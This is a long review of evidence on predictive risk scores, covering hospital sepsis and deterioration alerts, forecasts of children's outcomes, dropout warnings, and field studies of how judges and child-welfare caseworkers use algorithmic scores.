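These averages were consistently lower than Epic's own figures, and for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools, the difference was larger than the company's margin of error. Epic told TechTarget that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model had done well in an independent test.

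*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the new and old versions of a sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had refitted the new version to their own past patients. The new version raised the alerts while the old one ran silently. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. The comparison may favour the new version slightly, because a patient counted as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and the new version's alerts could prompt those orders. But sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

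The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of septic patients met the criteria before it had one. Wong and colleagues write that the new version outperforms the simple bedside scores for sepsis, but they rely on other studies for this and did not run those scores on the same patients.

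In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results and three years after Epic released the replacement, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model. Wong and colleagues don't explain why, but they say they couldn't run both versions silently, which would have been the ideal way to compare them fairly, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. That dependence also makes it hard for a hospital to turn the alerts off to find out whether they help.

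### A points score against commercial software

For patients whose condition is worsening from any cause, hospitals have a free simple baseline. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians in London published in 2012, gives points for breathing rate, blood oxygen, extra oxygen, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and alertness. Normal readings get no points. Take a patient who is fully alert and breathing ordinary air:

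| Reading | Points |
|---|---|
| 22 breaths a minute | 2 |
| Blood oxygen of 94% | 1 |
| Temperature of 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure of 105 | 1 |
| Pulse of 96 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** |

Patients with a total score of 5 or more should get an urgent review, and those with 7 or more should get an emergency response. Epic's rival product, the Epic Deterioration Index, is a regression on 31 measures from the electronic health record.

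*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The study counted patients as deteriorating if they died on the ward or moved from it to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. This happened in 4.6% of encounters. The last column of the table gives the median warning time when staff wait for a high-risk score.

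| Score | Type | AUC | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine learning, commercial | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 (a revision of NEWS) | Points, free | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points, free | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Commercial | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points, free | 0.757 | 5 hours |

A warning time of 0 hours means that at least half the deteriorating patients got no warning at that threshold. NEWS, which a nurse can add up without a computer, therefore beat the Epic index on both measures. But not every simple score did well, since the oldest points score had the lowest AUC.

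The machine-learning score, eCART, clearly beat all the others. At a threshold matched to a NEWS total of 5, it would have detected 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS, out of 16,693, while raising alerts on 41,540 fewer patients. That is a large reduction in work for a ward short of nurses. Edelson and Churpek helped to develop eCART and have a financial interest in it, so an independent repeat would be welcome. However, their figure for the Epic index is close to the 0.79 in the Northwell meta-analysis.

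The Danish study *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) compared how well NEWS and a machine-learning model predicted death within 24 hours across 2.08 million encounters at 15 hospitals. The model also used laboratory results and medical history. Across all patients, it correctly identified at most 1.9 more per 10,000 than NEWS did. Among patients who already had a NEWS total of 7 or more, it identified 78.1 more per 10,000. Most people on a ward have normal readings and are in no immediate danger, which a simple score shows as well as a complex one. A hospital could reasonably use NEWS for everyone and the complex model only for the sickest, though nobody has yet tested that arrangement in a trial.

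### Alerts that bring a team

The best argument for keeping the Epic Deterioration Index comes from RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group. In July 2026, Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals run by the group, before and after the hospitals began paging a rapid response team when the index reached its top category. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). Response teams attended 37.5% of the high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

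A score of ordinary accuracy can save lives if it prompts staff to treat patients earlier. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate, and a score that flags 100 people, including 25 of the 50. Suppose that early treatment saves one in five of the deteriorating patients who receive it. If staff act on half the alerts, they save 2.5 lives on average. With a more accurate score that flags 30 of the 50 in the same number of alerts, they would save 3. Acting on every alert from the original score would save 5, so in this example the hospital gains more by improving its response than by buying a better score.

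The New Jersey group put much of its effort into how staff responded to alerts. A committee began checking the index at the main hospital in February 2023 and adjusted it because it was oversensitive. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the committee set the top category at a score of 60 and decided to alert the response team instead of the patient's own doctor or bedside nurse. The doctor or nurse therefore no longer had to decide whether to call for help.

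It also makes the fall in deaths hard to attribute to the index. Andy Anderson, who co-wrote the study, told Southwick (2026) in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* that the hospitals had standardised their response teams and made sure a full team was available around the clock. According to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, the group also introduced a sepsis alert and began to review patients' deaths. Any of these changes might have saved lives without the index. The raw odds of death fell by about 24%, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with.

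The researchers credit the combination of training, alerts and automatic paging. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm".

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), a study at Stanford's hospital, had a stronger design. The hospital sent an alert when a patient's index reached 65, and the nurse and doctor were then supposed to meet and go through a checklist. The study compared patients just below and just above that threshold, a method called *regression discontinuity*. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is much like one whose score peaks at 66, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 65 is probably an effect of the alert. Using about 950 patients within seven points of the threshold, the researchers estimated that the alert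 reduced emergencies (calls to the response team, moves to intensive care, and cardiac or respiratory arrests) by 10.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero, but so imprecise that the alert could have prevented or caused several deaths per hundred patients.

A randomised trial provides better evidence that warnings can prevent deaths, although it tested a different kind of score. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to either usual care or a warning system that analysed nurses' notes as they wrote them. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it. The summary describes results for systems based on physiological measurements as mixed.

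None of these studies compared an alert based on a commercial index with one based on NEWS. They support paging a team when a patient's score is high, but the Yale results suggest that a free score could trigger the page just as well. A hospital that already has the Epic index in its records software would still need to do some work to switch, and either score is useful only if staff enter vital signs promptly.

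### Predicting a child's life from 13,000 facts

A patient's pulse and breathing are quite useful for predicting how the patient will do over the next 24 hours. Schools and welfare agencies often want to predict what will happen to a child years later, which is much harder. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues measured how much harder in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results they published in 2020.

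The challenge drew on a study that had followed several thousand children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. The organisers gave the competing teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
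- the child's grit, or perseverance
- whether the household had been evicted
- how much material hardship it had suffered
- whether the main caregiver had been laid off
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

Teams saw the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used advanced machine learning.

The organisers scored the teams by R², which here is the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between prediction and outcome, so even the best model for grades was often far off.

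The simple baseline was a regression with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the outcome at age 9, or a close substitute, such as earlier school performance. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than this baseline. The models tended to make their largest errors on the same children, and Salganik and colleagues found that the size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method.

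The teams trained their models on only about 2,100 families, with six times as many variables as families, whereas Dawes recommended 15 to 20 cases for every variable. Complicated methods might help more with data on millions of children, but few agencies have that many records, and almost none have interviewed every family five times.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin has large-scale records from its Dropout Early Warning System, which the state's education department has run since 2012. The system uses data such as test scores, attendance, disciplinary records and family income to predict whether middle-school pupils will graduate from high school on time. Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe examined nearly a decade of its results in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

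They found that the system accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out. To see whether its warnings helped, they compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs for its risk categories, as Gallo and colleagues did with patients at Stanford. The warnings might have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

In Wisconsin, pupils who are likely to drop out are concentrated in certain schools and districts. Perdomo and colleagues calculated that the state could therefore direct help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts, without scoring each child. They argue that this would hold even if the individual scores were highly accurate and the state had a programme that worked.

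Unlike a two-factor rule, this baseline gives every pupil in a school the same prediction. It also has practical advantages, since a new counsellor can help any pupil in the school and nobody has to tell teachers that software predicts a twelve-year-old will fail. The conclusion would not hold in a state where every school had a similar dropout rate, because school-level data would then be useless for choosing whom to help. The comparison is also only a calculation, since Wisconsin has not tried the alternative.

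### Inspectors and their lists

City inspectors also have too many cases for the time available, and a list of the riskiest premises could help them decide where to go first. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Hyunjin Kim and colleagues studied a pilot in which an inspections department tried two algorithms, one much more sophisticated than the other. Both predicted violations substantially better than the department's usual way of choosing where to inspect. Most of the gain came from using existing data in a simple heuristic, and additional data and sophistication added less.

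The improvement in prediction didn't carry over fully into the inspections. Inspectors were free to override the rankings and often did, partly because they had other organisational goals. A manager might accept finding fewer violations if that served those goals better, but Kim and colleagues found that the overrides brought no substantial improvement overall. They also interviewed 55 departments. Some had run pilots that used data to set priorities, and all of them left inspectors considerable freedom to decide.

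A city in this position would find the more sophisticated algorithm hard to justify, because it predicts little better than the heuristic and much of any improvement is lost when inspectors don't follow its list. When results are disappointing, managers also can't easily tell whether the list was poor or the inspectors ignored it, so a tool's weakness can go unnoticed.

### The case against predictive optimization

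Wang and colleagues use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes models that grade essays by imitating human graders, because they predict no future event, and software that predicts crime by neighbourhood, because it makes no decisions about individuals. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, the researchers chose eight systems to examine closely, including COMPAS, a college dropout tool and a hiring platform.

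"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven objections and argues that better engineering can't easily remove any of them. Several concern the gap between what a system predicts and what its users want. For example, a programme for patients with high medical needs selected people by predicted health care costs, which understate the needs of those with poor access to care. Others concern what happens after launch. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build it, so the tool greatly overstates the danger. People can also change their behaviour to suit a formula, and they struggle to contest a decision when they can't see how the system reached it. The remaining objections are that systems perform unequally for different groups and that social outcomes are hard to predict.

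Wang and colleagues conclude from this that such systems should be considered illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how they avoid the seven flaws. At present, critics have to prove that a system does harm.

In 2015 the economist Jens Ludwig, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues argued that many policy problems need only a good prediction, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem this simple. A school that can predict which pupils will drop out still doesn't know whether tutoring, a bus pass or a different teacher would help them, or whether the pupils at highest risk would benefit most.

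Hospital alerts are a partial exception. Sending a team to look at a patient costs little, does little harm and is usually more useful the sicker the patient is, so a prediction is enough to justify the visit, and the team can then work out what to do. The umbrella argument fits detention much less well, because detaining a defendant is expensive and can change the person's later behaviour.

Another objection is that the critics compare algorithms with perfection. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Inzlicht raises this objection to *AI Snake Oil*, a book by two of the four researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He points out that somebody has to decide who gets parole or the last intensive care bed, and that people deciding by intuition are also biased and inconsistent, and are harder to correct than algorithms. Researchers who found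 racial bias in the health care programme's algorithm, for example, largely removed it by reformulating the algorithm.

Inzlicht is right that the alternative matters, and Meehl's and Dawes's results support him on human judgement. But his example of a better method is a points score for graduate applicants, which anyone can work out by hand. Wang and colleagues accept that such formulas can match machine learning. The two sides therefore disagree less about simple rules than about whether institutions should require evidence that a complicated model performs well before using it. The findings on the sepsis model and the Fragile Families Challenge favour requiring that evidence, and eCART shows that a complicated model can sometimes meet the requirement.

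A simple rule is easier to check, but some of the seven objections still apply to it. A rule fitted to arrest records still predicts arrests instead of crimes, and simple rules go out of date like any other model.

### Why more data adds little years ahead

No method can fully predict distant outcomes, because they depend partly on events that haven't happened yet. A questionnaire completed at age 9 can't record that a parent will later lose a job, that the family will move, or that a teacher will take an interest in a struggling pupil.

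Suppose a child's standing at school correlates at 0.9 from one year to the next, and the rest of the variation is new each year and unpredictable. Over six years the correlation falls to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, which gives an R² of 0.28. Even perfect knowledge of the child's standing at age 9 would reduce the squared error in predicting their standing at age 15 by only 28%.

Suppose a researcher has only one imperfect measure of that standing, such as a test score that correlates with it at 0.8. The score's correlation with the outcome is then 0.53 × 0.8, or about 0.42, which gives an R² of 0.18. In this example, thousands of further variables could raise the R² to at most 0.28, by measuring the child's present situation more exactly. In practice they would raise it less, because many of them overlap with the test score and the researcher has to estimate all their weights from a limited sample.

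In real life, some facts about a family have effects that appear only later, and a model that detected them could predict better than the example allows. In 2024, Ian Lundberg and colleagues looked for such facts by interviewing 40 families from the Fragile Families study. They distinguished errors caused by learning a poor rule from errors that even the best possible rule would make, because researchers never measured something important or because it happened after the last interview.

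Hospitals avoid much of this problem by recalculating scores every few minutes. A patient whose blood pressure drops gets a new score soon afterwards, whereas a pupil's risk category may be based on information that is months old. An agency may therefore improve its forecasts more by repeating a short assessment every year than by adding questions to a long one.

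## Field studies of what judges and caseworkers do with scores, 2018–2026

A risk score can change what happens to a defendant or a child only if it changes the decision of the official who reads it. Many critics of risk tools have feared that officials would follow the scores too readily and make wrong decisions when the scores were wrong. This fear draws on research about pilots and doctors.

### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

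*Automation bias* means following automated advice when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on it in 1999. Students in a simple flight simulator watched gauges and responded to events. Some had only the gauges, while others also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, but it sometimes missed an event or recommended an action the gauges showed to be wrong.

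When the aid missed an event, students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges were reliable.

Similar errors occur outside the simulator. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in 2012, many of them about software that advises doctors. In the studies whose results they could pool, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in 2010 that experts are as prone to automation bias as novices and that practice alone doesn't remove it. They attributed it largely to attention, because people with several tasks stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

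If judges behaved like this, they would seldom override a risk tool, their mistakes would come to resemble the tool's, and a harsh tool would make them harsher. A high rate of agreement would not be enough to show this behavior, because a judge and a tool that both consider past convictions will often agree even if the judge ignores the tool.

It isn't clear that judges would defer to scores the way pilots defer to instruments. A judge with four minutes per hearing has good reason to rely on a score as a shortcut. But a judge considers one person at a time, while a pilot monitors many gauges at once, and no court tool is right nearly as often as a cockpit instrument.

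### Kentucky's judges return to their habits

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the effects using more than one million criminal cases. The abstract of her study, in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), reports a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

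The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, and by more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. This large change in bail is consistent with the small change in releases if many of these defendants would otherwise have paid bail and gone home.

By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the 13-point rise had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Under automation bias, judges would instead have checked the tool less as they got used to it. But the law put pressure on judges at the same time as it gave them scores, so the early change may have been a response to the legislature, and the later decline may show that pressure wearing off.

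The economist Albright isolated the effect of algorithmic recommendations through a natural experiment in which bail judges received them in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, an effect large enough to show that judges do not simply ignore tools. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the consequences judges faced for mistakes, an explanation distinct from misplaced trust.

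### Virginia's judges spare the young

In a brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) used Kentucky and Virginia to argue that a tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it. Virginia introduced its tool for nonviolent offenders statewide in July 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheets and, if the score fell below a cut-off, ticked the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover page. Judges had to turn to a later page to see the exact score.

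Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below and just above the cut-off for recommending an alternative sentence. People who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative sentence received one.

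To measure the overall effect, the researchers compared how sentences changed for offenders who were eligible for scoring and for those who weren't. The average incarceration rate and sentence length for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because judges had become more lenient towards people with low scores and harsher towards people with high ones. If this had moved prison places to the riskiest offenders, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. The scores' influence also appeared to decline over time, which the researchers took to mean that judges didn't find the scores useful.

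The result was disappointing partly because judges tended to be more lenient with young defendants than the tool recommended. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young people high scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. The table shows how the tool changed the treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, and what Stevenson and Doleac estimate would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

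| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

This is an example of the omitted payoff problem, since the judges may have known that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend but given weight to other considerations. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier studies overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason.

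Selective use was sometimes less defensible. The researchers found no statewide change in racial disparities, but the gap widened in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient with white defendants with high scores than with black defendants with the same scores.

The lack of a safety gain had two other possible explanations. Prison might have made the high-scoring offenders more likely to reoffend afterwards, but Stevenson and Doleac found that it reduced their reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The tool might also have been too weak to help. Even the best model they could build explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, and it is unclear how much that would have added to what a judge already knew from the case file.

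In the published version of the study (2024), Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the tool, incarceration would have fallen, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

### Most overrides do worse than the tool

Virginia's judges could pursue several aims at once, which makes it hard to say whether their overrides were mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a narrower task, bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

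Judges often overrode the tool. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that they rejected 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one. Release rates still dropped sharply at the point where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so the tool did influence their decisions.

A judge might override a tool out of a general preference for releasing more people, without disagreeing about who is risky. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, they compared how many of those 80 missed court or were arrested with how many would have if the 80 defendants with the lowest scores had been released instead.

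Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges therefore give an idea of what similar defendants detained by strict judges would have done. The researchers extrapolated from this pattern to estimate the missing outcomes.

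On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, over what the tool's choices would have produced. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool. The other 10% did better, which is about six people, based on Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's count of 62 judges in the study. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

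The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have made better use of facts the tool didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. After these judges heard a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other people fell by up to about 12 percentage points. The successful judges' release rate showed no such drop.

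These judges relied on the tool too little, the opposite of automation bias. The tool was a points checklist, and Angelova and colleagues found that it performed almost as well as a complex machine-learning model. A simple formula would therefore have beaten most of the judges, as Meehl and Dawes would have predicted. The exact shares depend on the extrapolation. An analysis that doesn't use the random assignment of judges can only place the share who did worse than the tool between 0% and 98%.

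### A randomised trial in Dane County

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided much of this guesswork by randomising who saw the score. A court employee numbered new cases in sequence. The clerk's office calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only for even-numbered ones. Everything else about the hearing stayed the same. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court.

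The judge's decision differed from the PSA recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Agreement was 5.6 percentage points higher when the judge had the printout, with a margin of error of about four points. The judge's decision usually matched the recommendation even without the printout, so most of the agreement did not depend on seeing the score.

The researchers then had to find out whether the printout reduced errors. A judge errs by giving a signature bond to someone who is arrested again, and court records show how often that happens. A judge also errs by demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but because of the selective labels problem, no record can show how often that happens. The table, calculated from an earlier version of the data published by Imai and colleagues, shows how randomisation gets round this problem.

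| Share of all cases in the group | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Suppose that 70% of all arrestees would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Only the case number determined which cases had a printout, so that share should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Without the printout, 52.4% of arrestees got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, which leaves 17.6% who must have had to post cash needlessly. With the printout, the same subtraction gives 16.9%. The difference of 0.7 points would be the same if the true share were 65% or 75%, because the assumed share cancels out. The printout's effect on how often the judge demanded cash needlessly can therefore be measured, even though these data don't reveal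 how often that happened.

Adding the 1.1-point fall in arrests after signature bonds gives a total reduction in errors of just under two points. With samples this size, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so chance could easily explain the difference. Using the slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant effect on either type of error, overall or for men, women, white or non-white arrestees. A modest benefit or harm is still possible.

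The result counts against automation bias because the PSA recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's own decisions. A judge who deferred to them would have demanded cash bail much more often with the printout, yet the share of cash bail barely changed. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on the same trial, does describe some influence. Low scores made cash bail somewhat less likely, and high scores somewhat more likely. Bail types and amounts were also clearly less varied in cases with a printout, so the score may have made the judge more consistent without making the decisions more accurate.

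### Would the PSA have done better alone?

No court made decisions from the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had in the cases where it disagreed with the judge. Within those limits, following the PSA alone would have led to needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. Its overall error rate was clearly higher than the judge's only for non-white arrestees.

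They ran the same test on Llama 3, an openly available language model, which recommended bail or release based on the same facts the PSA uses. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions and included more needless cash bail. The comparison is narrow because the model was not given the police officer's affidavit, and the best models of 2026 are much more capable.

Much of the apparent conflict with the mid-Atlantic study, in which the tool beat most of the judges, comes from how the two studies measure performance. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured only how well judges and the tool identified risky people. In the Dane County comparison, the PSA could recommend cash bail more often than the judge did, and each needless cash bail counted as an error. Demanding cash from people who would probably stay out of trouble adds more errors than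 it prevents, so the harsher decision-maker tends to score worse even if it ranks people by risk just as well.

The judge was clearly preferable to the PSA if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest after a signature bond. The researchers varied this ratio from 0.01 to 100 and found no value at which the PSA was clearly preferable. The best rule they found for using the printout was to show it to the judge only when both risk scores are fairly high and the tool also flags a risk of violence. This would prevent about one error in every 100 cases.

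The trial has other limits. The county randomised cases for 30 months, but the published results cover only the first 12, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the final analysis. The trial covered one county and, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, only one judge. That judge may have learned from the printouts how the PSA works and used that knowledge in cases without one, which would make the measured effect too small. The researchers used only first arrests partly to reduce this risk.

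### Judges have simple rules of their own

Interviews help explain why judges follow a score in one case and not the next. Esthappan found that judges describe using pretrial scores selectively, sometimes to support a decision they already favour. In *Ghosting the Machine*, a study of judges' resistance to a recidivism tool, Pruss (2023) objects that much research assumes, without any evidence, that officials will rely on such tools uncritically.

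Practical obstacles can also keep judges from acting on a score. *Judging Risk*, which includes a survey of judges, considers whether some fail to divert low-risk offenders because their area has too few treatment places. Such a judge might trust the tool and still send the person to jail.

Another obstacle is that judges already have rules. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton gave British magistrates hypothetical bail cases, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of the magistrates. Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. In an American study from 1975, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

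A recent example comes from Harris County, where magistrates' decisions mostly fit small decision trees. Manchanda and colleagues found that age was an important predictor of the decisions of all 21 magistrates, and the number of past warrants was an important predictor for 19. But the magistrates used these facts differently. The trees fitted to two magistrates' decisions gave opposite results for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. A tool that counts youth as a risk would match what one of these magistrates already does and conflict with what the other does.

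The researchers also read the court forms for 100 decisions that no simple tree could explain. All involved an error on the form, a criminal record from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the database left out. In one pair of family assault cases with the same recorded features, the magistrate released one defendant on a personal bond but not the other, because the other's assault was much more serious. A tool that uses only the recorded charge would treat the two alike, so overriding it in such a case would be reasonable.

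A judge who follows a private rule can err by using a poor rule or by applying a good one inconsistently. In New York bail data that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, a model trained to copy the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. Dawes's "model of the judge" also outperformed real judges.

The court evidence as a whole fits the view that judges use scores selectively much better than the view that they defer to them blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find no sign of over-reliance, and point to Virginia, where the tool's influence shrank over time. They cite a 2019 review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The studies with stronger designs cover only a few places and tools, nearly all of them American.

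### Caseworkers meet a number from 1 to 20

Override statistics can't show what officials were thinking. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of child-protection meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect, for an average of about 12 minutes each, and decided whether to send an investigator. Some teams, chosen at random, also had a score from 1 to 20 rating the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years.

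The tool used 460 predictors from past records but no information from the new report. Caseworkers were supposed to consider the score after their first discussion. When the score matched their view, they said so and moved on. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite, you're good."

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called mid-range scores useless. The team had to decide whether to investigate, and a score of 8 or 12 favoured neither choice. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score, which would have let a team set a threshold, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. The percentages were quite low, at under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20.

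The team paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but usually explained away the ones that surprised them. Caseworkers said that the tool gave too much weight to old records or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked information about the family's present situation. In one case, they decided against an investigation despite a score of 19 because earlier inquiries had dealt with the old concerns.

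Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool had no access to the new report, but others were guesses. Caseworkers had three hours of training, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials. Caseworkers often assumed that parents' criminal records had raised a score, though the tool didn't use those records.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times from no investigation to further action. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about leaving an allegation of sexual abuse to be handled in an existing case. Across the transcripts, decisions had no statistically significant relationship with scores.

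The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and people may behave differently on camera. The order of events probably mattered too, because caseworkers who have agreed on a decision before they see the score already have a position to defend.

### Trials in which a score helped children

A larger experiment shows that officials can benefit from a score without always following it. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports to a child-protection agency. In some cases, teams had access to a score from 1 to 20, made by the same research centre that worked on the Douglas County tool. They consulted it in at least 73% of those cases. Children in the group with access later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

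The teams achieved this by sending investigators to more of the children who were later harmed and to fewer of those in better health. They didn't investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings show that teams with the score talked more about family structure and recent changes at home, which may explain how they did it. Grimon and Mills think these teams spent less effort searching through a family's history and so had more attention left for the new allegation.

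If that explanation is right, the benefit may depend little on how accurate the prediction is. A one-page summary of each family's past contact with the agency might have freed as much of the workers' attention, but the trial didn't include one. The researchers did estimate how the tool would have performed alone, and concluded that workers who had the score probably did better.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These supervisors followed the scores more closely than the Colorado caseworkers did, but again mainly at the top of the scale.

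Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a screening tool when it showed them a wrong score, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The wrong scores came from a technical fault that miscalculated some of the tool's inputs. Most of the errors were mild, but workers who trusted the scores blindly would have followed right and wrong ones equally often.

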